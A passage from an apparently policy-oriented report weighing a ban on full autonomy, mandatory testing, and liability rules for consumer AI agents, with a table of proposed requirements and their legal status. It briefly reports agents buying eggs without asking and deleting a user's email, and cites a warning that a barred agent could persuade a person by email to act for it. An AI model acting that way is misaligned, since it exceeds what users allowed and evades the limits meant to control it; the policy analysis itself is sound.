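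A ban on full autonomy would not have prevented most of the accidents in this report. The agent that bought eggs without asking and the one that deleted Yue's email were far from fully autonomous, and both had a person who was supposed to be in control. Supporters of a ban can reply that it is aimed at future products, since sellers are removing approval requests and letting agents work in the background. Muse already builds its own tools, within limits that Meta sets. Fixed limits may also become less effective as agents improve. Shavit and colleagues warned that an agent barred from an action could persuade a person by email to take it instead.

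Others want companies to get a licence or pass mandatory tests before they sell an agent. Buyers can't detect a failure that happens once in 1,000 tasks, and a lawsuit may come too late. For example, Air AI's customers stood to recover almost nothing because the company had spent the money.

Testing is expensive, though, and agents change every month. The 3,000 error-free runs needed to rule out an error rate of one in 1,000 with 95% confidence would cost about $76,500 at GPT-5.5's $25.50 per attempt in *OSWorld 2.0*. Household errands are shorter and would cost less, but the tester might have to repeat the tests after every major update. A large company could easily afford this, but volunteers who maintain a free agent might have to give up. Mandatory testing could leave consumers with fewer sellers to choose from. A lighter rule could require tests only for payments, deletions and messages,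 where errors do the most harm.

A third group would rely on liability and competition. If sellers had to give refunds when an agent bought the wrong $400 ticket, at an average cost of 40 cents per purchase in the earlier example, they would adopt any guardrail that prevented the error for less, without a regulator having to choose it. Unreliable sellers would pay more in refunds and lose customers. A refund rule would also keep working as the technology changed.

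At present, the user usually bears that 40-cent loss, so the seller saves nothing by preventing the error. Few people will sue over a small loss, and many will never notice one. Competition can also work against safety, because customers see the price and not the failure rate. Shavit and colleagues expected companies to face pressure to cut monitoring so they could undercut each other on price.

Liability is probably the best tool for ordinary losses that a user notices and can prove. The case for a narrow testing requirement is stronger for permanent deletions and large payments, because compensation may not repair the harm or the seller may be unable to pay it. Both would work better if sellers had to publish how often their agents make serious mistakes, which would cost much less than a licence.

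### Requirements and their legal status

The last column covers the laws described in this section as of December 2026. "High-risk uses" are those the EU AI Act classifies as high-risk. The Act's duties for these uses do not yet apply.

| Requirement | Who proposes it | Where it is law |
|---|---|---|
| Testing before release | Shavit and colleagues, IMDA, the scientists who met in Singapore | EU, for the most capable models, and later for high-risk uses; in the UK, a business that doesn't take steps to make its agent comply may break consumer law |
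| Limits on access | Shavit and colleagues, IMDA, Frontier Model Forum, the scientists | No specific duty for an ordinary consumer agent |
| Approval of risky actions | Shavit and colleagues, IMDA, Frontier Model Forum | No specific duty for an ordinary consumer agent; EU human oversight later for high-risk uses |
| Logs | Shavit and colleagues, IMDA, Frontier Model Forum, the scientists | EU, later for high-risk uses; EU courts can order sellers to disclose evidence in product liability cases |
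| A stop control | Shavit and colleagues, IMDA, the scientists | EU, later for high-risk uses |
| Incident reports | The scientists | EU, for serious incidents involving the most capable models |
| Redress | Shavit and colleagues, who want someone accountable for every uncompensated direct harm | EU, for injury, damaged property and lost private data; UK, for breaches of consumer law; California bars the defence that the AI acted autonomously |
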